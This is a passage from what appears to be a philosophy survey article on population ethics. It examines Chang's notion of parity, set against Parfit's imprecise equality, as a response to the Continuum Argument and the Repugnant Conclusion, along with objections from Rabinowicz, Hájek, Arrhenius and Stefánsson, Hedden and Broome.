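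The steps in this example are not very convincing. Suppose that well-being did have units and the upper-class lives were at level 100. With 1,050 people, the total would be higher than at the start only if everyone were still above level 95.2. If lower-class lives are more than about 5 per cent less good, at least one step reduces the total, so even a utilitarian would not regard every step as an improvement. One extra person in a thousand is also not the large gain in numbers that Compensation calls for. Chang invites readers who doubt the steps to change the figures, but adding many more people at each step makes it less obvious that the final population is not better.

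Chang's more general argument is stronger. Suppose we sort things into the excellent, the very good, the good, the mediocre and the poor. Perhaps enough excellent things are better than any number of poor ones, but it is much less plausible that they are better than any number of very good or even mediocre ones. A series might still lead us to the false conclusion that a fairly large amount of mediocrity is better than a smaller amount of excellence. Parfit's lexical claim would not help in that case, although his idea of imprecision still might.

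To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion itself, Chang's answer needs something closer to Parfit's claim. Denying the conclusion means holding that there could be a large population with excellent lives that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than. This is weaker than lexical superiority, because the excellent population need not be better and the two could be on a par. But it still limits what adding more lives barely worth living can achieve, however many are added.

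### Is imprecise equality already parity?

| | Parfit | Chang |
|---|---|---|
| How P and Q are related | Imprecisely equal | On a par |
| Where the explanation starts | The value of each thing, which has no exact position on a line | The difference in value between two things |
| Whether B is better than A | No, on a literal reading | Yes, in the case Chang treats as hardest |
| Whether very different things can be exactly equally good | No | Sometimes |
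| Whether the answer needs lexical superiority | Yes | No |

Chang argues that Parfit's imprecise equality is not a kind of equality. Everything is exactly as good as itself, but nothing can be imprecisely equal to itself, because no third thing could be both better than it and not better than it. Equality is also transitive, unlike imprecise equality. So although something imprecisely better is still better, two things that are imprecisely equal are not equal. Chang concludes that imprecise equality is already a fourth relation and that we should call it parity. She reasonably objects to saving trichotomy by grouping exact and imprecise equality together as "loosely equivalent", since this only puts two different relations under one name.

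This counts against Parfit only if he believed in trichotomy, and Chang calls her evidence for that "mostly circumstantial". Parfit blamed mistakes about value on the assumption of precision and did not mention trichotomy. In conversation he sometimes listed six relations: precisely better, worse and equal, and imprecisely better, worse and equal. But this list also supports the reading that he did not believe in trichotomy. If we ignore precision, the two kinds of "better" become one relation, as do the two kinds of "worse". By Chang's own argument, the two kinds of "equal" remain distinct, which leaves four relations, as Chang believes.

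Her 2022 chapter raises a different objection. It argues that if imprecise equality is a form of equality, we should be able to improve Q enough to make it better than P, and the series could continue. But Chang argued in 2016 that imprecise equality is *not* a form of equality. If it is not, Parfit can say that Q remains no better than P however many people are added, and Chang needs the same to be true of parity.

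The two views also grew closer because Parfit and Chang discussed them. When Parfit was preparing his Schock Prize lecture, he asked Chang whether he should mention differences between things, because he knew that she understood parity in those terms. She encouraged him to, partly to bring imprecise equality closer to parity. In a note to the 2022 chapter, she says the main remaining difference is that Parfit still thinks in terms of trichotomy. If that reading is wrong, they disagree about P and Q mostly over what to call the relation, since both would say that Q is comparable with P but is not better, worse or exactly as good.

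Chang and Parfit do disagree about the top of the series, where Chang can accept that B is better than A. This makes her answer more plausible, but the advantage comes from where she puts the break, not from what she calls the relation. Parfit could put the break in the same place by saying that only some neighbouring populations are imprecisely equal, as his wording sometimes allows.

Writers who use the word "parity" may not mean Chang's relation. In 2007, Mozaffar Qizilbash applied what he called parity to Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, an earlier argument related to the one about Raised A Plus. Chang says his relation is what most people call incomparability, because he identifies it by the Small Improvement Argument, which Raz used to argue for incomparability.

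Chrisoula Andreou offers a third view in "Parity without Imprecise Equality", a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume. As the title indicates, Andreou separates the two relations that Chang wants to treat as the same. Chang describes Andreou's earlier work as explaining parity through categories such as "excellent" and "mediocre", which are ranked from better to worse. On this approach, if neither of two careers is better and they are not exactly equally good, they might be on a par because both are excellent. Parfit's definition of imprecise equality does not mention a shared category, so the disagreement is about more than terminology.

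Chang replies that sharing a category is not enough for parity, because two excellent things may be equally good. She also rejects the idea that categories of value must be ranked as better, worse or equal. This matters for Parfit's series because two neighbouring populations in different categories cannot be on a par if everything in the higher category is better than everything in the lower one. Parity could then break the chain only between neighbours in the same category.

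## Objections to the parity answer

A large enough improvement usually ends parity. If a law career is on a par with a philosophy career, a high enough salary will make the law career better. If adding enough people to Q could likewise make it better than P, a defender of the Continuum Argument would add them and continue down the series. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, raise this problem for a similar series of pains, each less intense but longer than the one before. Even if neighbours in such a series are neither better, worse nor equally good, the argument is blocked only if no increase in quantity can change that relation. The parity answer therefore requires P and Q to remain on a par however many people we add to Q.

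Chang accepts that Q would stay on a par with P even if Q contained 10^100 people. She denies that adding people could make Q better than P, so it could not make Q exactly as good either, because one more person would then make Q better. She also thinks that adding people could not make the two incomparable. In her view, such large numbers are a bigger problem for believers in incomparability, who have to say that 10^100 people cannot be compared with 1,000 others whose lives are only slightly better. But her own position is also hard to believe, since it means that the larger population would not be better.

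### Neighbourhoods and swamping

Chang explains persistence by dividing a value into "neighbourhoods", which are different ways of being significant with respect to that value. She compares them to the neighbourhoods of a city. Some are better places to live than others, but Soho and the Upper West Side may be on a par, because an extra coffee bar improves the Upper West Side without making it better than Soho. If two neighbourhoods of value are on a par, everything in one is on a par with everything in the other.

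In her example, Parfit's series begins with large numbers of upper-class lives, then moves to very large numbers of middle-class lives and extremely large numbers of lower-class lives. Each of these neighbourhoods is better than the one before. The next neighbourhood contains vast numbers of people at subsistence, who have only the minimum needed to survive in a rich country. Chang supposes that it is on a par with the lower-class one. If P is the last lower-class population and Q is the first at subsistence, adding people to Q leaves it in the same neighbourhood, and therefore on a par with P.

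This account describes how parity could persist but gives little reason to think it would. A critic doubts that P is on a par with *every* larger population at subsistence, and the claim that the two neighbourhoods are on a par already assumes that it is. It is also odd that extra people can outweigh a slight loss of quality just before the boundary, while no number of them can outweigh a similar loss at the boundary.

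Chang also argues that some neighbourhoods "swamp" quantity. She compares 65 years of excruciating torture with 70 years of very slightly milder torture. Either would leave you unable to live anything like a normal life, and she thinks this swamps the badness of the extra years. The two ordeals are not equally painful, because making the 65 years slightly milder would improve them without making them better than the 70 years. So she concludes that they are on a par, and would remain so if the longer ordeal were longer still. Similarly, she claims that a billion people at subsistence are on a par with a billion and one hundred thousand at subsistence, and with any larger number.

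This conflicts with what Chang says elsewhere. She counts P+ as better than P because it has more people at the same quality of life. The larger population at subsistence differs from the smaller one in the same way, yet she says it is only on a par with it. Chang says the additional lives do add value, but that the neighbourhood swamps it. That would make the value of the whole depend on more than the value its parts contribute, and her proof that parity persists assumes there are no such effects. Swamping would also weaken her case against equality, which relied on one extra person making Q better. The torture example is also hard to accept. If quantity no longer matters, five more years of torture at the same intensity would not make the ordeal worse, but anyone facing 70 years of it would have good reason to want to be released after 65.

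Persistence does not require any of this. It requires that extra people never make Q better than P, but they can still make Q better than it was before. The crude rule used earlier to illustrate Parfit's view has both features. So Chang can give up the example of the billion people and keep her premise about P+. She then loses an explanation of why parity persists, but that explanation did not favour parity in particular, since she grants that believers in trichotomy could appeal to swamping too, although she thinks they would find it hard to defend.

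### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz (2022) offers a different explanation in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, analysing value in terms of the attitudes we ought to have. One thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. It can be reasonable to give quality of life so much weight that one prefers P however many people Q contains, but it can also be reasonable to prefer Q. Adding people to Q does not make the preference for P unreasonable, so the two remain on a par.

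The first of Chang's two complaints about this is that Rabinowicz must allow a very wide range of ways of weighing quality against quantity. If the same range is permissible in other comparisons, some things that are clearly better than others will turn out to be only on a par with them. This is a real worry, but it applies to her view too. She also has to say that Q is not better than P when Q contains 10^100 people, and someone who finds Q clearly better will object to both accounts.

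Chang also objects that Rabinowicz has to reject the Simple View, on which every life worth living makes the world better in one way. The model Rabinowicz developed with Alan Hájek does not seem to require this, because each permissible ranking in it can place the larger of two populations higher whenever their quality of life is the same. In Chang's own example of the billion people, by contrast, additional good lives fail to make a population better.

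### Almost better

Neither parity nor Compensation explains why Q seems *better* than P, and not merely no worse. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that we mistake "almost better" for "better". They call two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and they argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. One thing is "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible rankings, but not quite all, put it above the other.

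Their example is a series of four populations, each larger than the one before, whose members spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and the local army band. A life of muzak is drab, and no number of drab lives can make up for the loss of real music. But there are three permissible views about where muzak begins:

| Rank | Only the army band is muzak | Kenny G is muzak too | Strauss is muzak too |
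|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| 2 | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| 3 | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| 4 | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G. But all three put Bach above the army band. So a series in which each population is almost better than the one before it can end with one that is simply worse than the first. Two out of three is not "nearly all", but the proportion rises as the series gets longer. In a series of a hundred populations, like the one from level 100 to level 1, each population can rank above the one before it in 98 of 99 rankings, while A ranks above Z in all 99.

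A defender of parity could borrow this explanation. But if all permissible rankings except one favour Q, we plausibly ought to choose Q, as Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) point out in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*. The Continuum Argument could then be restated as an argument about which population we ought to choose. Chang's own account avoids this problem, because she holds that when two things are on a par, we have sufficient reason to choose either.

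### A route through unequal populations

Arrhenius and Stefánsson also present an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that does not use the step premise. It resembles the Raised A Plus argument and relies on two principles:

- *Dominance Addition:* Making everyone in a population better off and adding other people whose lives are worth living makes the population better.
- *Inequality Aversion:* Take any number of people at a high level, and any two lower levels. If there are enough people at the lowest level, it would be better for everyone to be at the middle level instead.

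Starting from A, we first raise everyone's level and add many people who are somewhat worse off than the people in A were. We then put everyone at the same level, between the levels of the two groups and slightly below A's original level. The two principles imply that each change is an improvement, and repeating the changes leads to Z.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson direct the argument at Hájek and Rabinowicz, but Chang also has to reject one of the principles. They think the best candidate is Dominance Addition, on the ground that the added people introduce inequality, and they argue that this leads to trouble. Here is their case with illustrative numbers:

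| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A′ | 1,000 people at level 50 |
| A′+ | 1,000 people at level 60 and 1,000 at level 80 |
| B′ | 2,000 people at level 55 |

If inequality matters enough to block Dominance Addition, it may also prevent A′+ from being better than A′. B′ is at least as good as A′, since it has more people, all of them better off, and no inequality. In that case, A′+ cannot be better than B′ either, or it would be better than A′ by transitivity. But that conclusion violates the Pareto premise, which says that one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second.

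Someone could reject Dominance Addition without appealing to inequality by claiming that A has a special value because *everyone* in it has a fantastic life. That would not count against A′+, where everyone is better off than in A′. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that no traditional view about distribution gives special importance to everyone having a fantastic life. Chang's neighbourhoods might provide a reason to do so, but she would need to argue for it.

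Anyone who rejects only Dominance Addition and still believes that A is better than Z faces a further problem. Imagine a population, A\*, with as many people as A, all much better off, plus a vast number whose lives are barely worth living. If there are enough of these extra people, Inequality Aversion implies that some version of Z is better than A\*. If A is better than that version of Z, it is also better than A\*. Making everyone in A much better off and adding people with lives worth living would then make things worse, not merely leave the two populations on a par.

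It would be better for Chang to reject Inequality Aversion, as Parfit in effect does when he denies that B is better than Raised A Plus. She can then accept that A′+ is better than A′, which removes the Pareto problem. But she then shares Parfit's difficulty with Non-Elitism, since at some point no number of gains to worse-off people could outweigh a slight loss to one of the best-off. Chang can reply that the gains make up for the loss in the sense that the resulting population is on a par with the original. Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider the similar suggestion that the result is only almost better, and find it too implausible.

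### "Not worse" and "at least as good"

Parity makes the wording of Pareto principles important. In *Parity and Pareto*, Brian Hedden discusses the Strong Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers say "not worse" instead of "at least as good". This makes the principle stronger, because it then also covers changes whose results are on a par with the previous situation for some people, and so neither worse nor at least as good for them. Hedden rejects the stronger version because it makes betterness cyclical.

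For example, suppose that a career in philosophy is on a par with both a law career and a slightly better-paid law career.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Law | Better-paid law | Philosophy |
| Ben | Philosophy | Law | Better-paid law |
| Cat | Better-paid law | Philosophy | Law |

World 2 is better than World 1 for Ann and not worse for Ben or Cat, so it is better overall on the "not worse" version. For similar reasons, World 3 is better than World 2, and World 1 is better than World 3.

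This does not undermine the Pareto premise that Arrhenius and Stefánsson use, which applies only when everyone in one population is better off than anyone in the other. But their argument also requires B′ to be *at least as good* as A′. If B′ were on a par with A′, A′+ could be better than B′ without being better than A′. They have good grounds for the stronger claim, since B′ has more people and better lives.

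The circle does not refute parity either. Chang can accept the "at least as good" version, which Hedden and Muñoz defend in *Dimensions of value*. But she has to accept that a change can make someone better off and nobody worse off without being an improvement. This is less strange than it sounds, because the three worlds contain the same three careers and differ only in who has which.

### Is the Continuum Argument invalid?

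Broome thinks no fourth relation is needed, because Parfit's argument is invalid. In his view, a series of improvements may never reach Z if the losses of quality keep shrinking.

The following ordering, invented for illustration and not taken from Broome, shows how this could happen. Let the value of n people at level w be w × n/(n + 1).

| People | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 90 |
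| 99 | 99 | 98.01 |
| Any number | 98 | Less than 98 |
| 300 | 98.5 | About 98.17 |

The 99 people at level 99 are better than the nine at level 100. No number of people at level 98 would be better than those 99, but 300 people at level 98.5 would be. The step premise is therefore true if the losses may shrink, because extra people can always outweigh some smaller loss, but it is false if each step has a fixed size, such as one level. Any population better than the original nine people must be above level 90, so a series of improvements that starts with them never reaches Z. This is so even though adding people at the same level always makes a population better and any two populations are precisely comparable.

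The formula shows that such a view is consistent, not that it is plausible. It makes ten billion people at level 100 better than any number at level 99, though a different formula could let additional people count for more. The formula does have one advantage over Chang's neighbourhoods, because no particular level of well-being marks a boundary. The limit depends on the starting population, and for nine people at level 50 it would be 45.

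To reach Z, the argument needs the stronger premise that there is a finite series of populations from A down to Z, each better than the one before. Broome points out that this premise is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. If Z is better than A, those two populations form such a series, and if there is a longer series, Z is better than A by transitivity.

Broome also explains why the premise seems attractive. It says that there is one size of loss that extra people can outweigh in every population. He doubts that our intuitions can reliably distinguish this from the weaker claim that, for any population, there is some loss small enough for extra people to outweigh. He compares the two claims with a version of Zeno's paradox. An arrow in flight always has some small distance left to go, but it does not follow that there is one small distance that it always has left. If there were, the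 arrow would never arrive. He adds that many people do not accept even the weaker claim about populations, because they think that adding people is neither good nor bad. When economists assess a road safety project, for example, they count the lives it saves but not the children whom the survivors later have.

Broome considers the possibility that well-being comes in tiny indivisible units. The losses then could not shrink forever, and Parfit's argument would be valid. But its premise could then be false, though only for populations far larger than any that could exist, so Broome thinks our ethical conclusions should stay the same.

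He is right that denying Parfit's conclusion does not require parity. But his explanation of the stronger premise's appeal is less convincing for a single step. The ordering above ranks 99 people at level 99 as better than 10^100 people at level 98, which is hard to believe even for someone who is not confused about the two claims. Any complete ordering has the same kind of implausible implication if it ranks A above Z and counts a larger population as better than a smaller one at the same level.

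Parity avoids part of this problem, as imprecision does for Parfit: however many people we add to Q, it is neither better nor worse than P. Broome replies that this is possible only if there is already a limit like the one at level 90, and that such a limit is enough to make the Repugnant Conclusion false. That is true, but the limit only determines which populations are *better* than A. It leaves open whether the others are worse than A or on a par with it, and the same question arises for each pair of neighbours. Parity is not what blocks the argument, but it can make the limit easier to accept. Incomparability would do this too, since it also implies that Q is not worse than P. So this is a reason to prefer parity to incomparability only if Chang's arguments that P and Q are comparable succeed.
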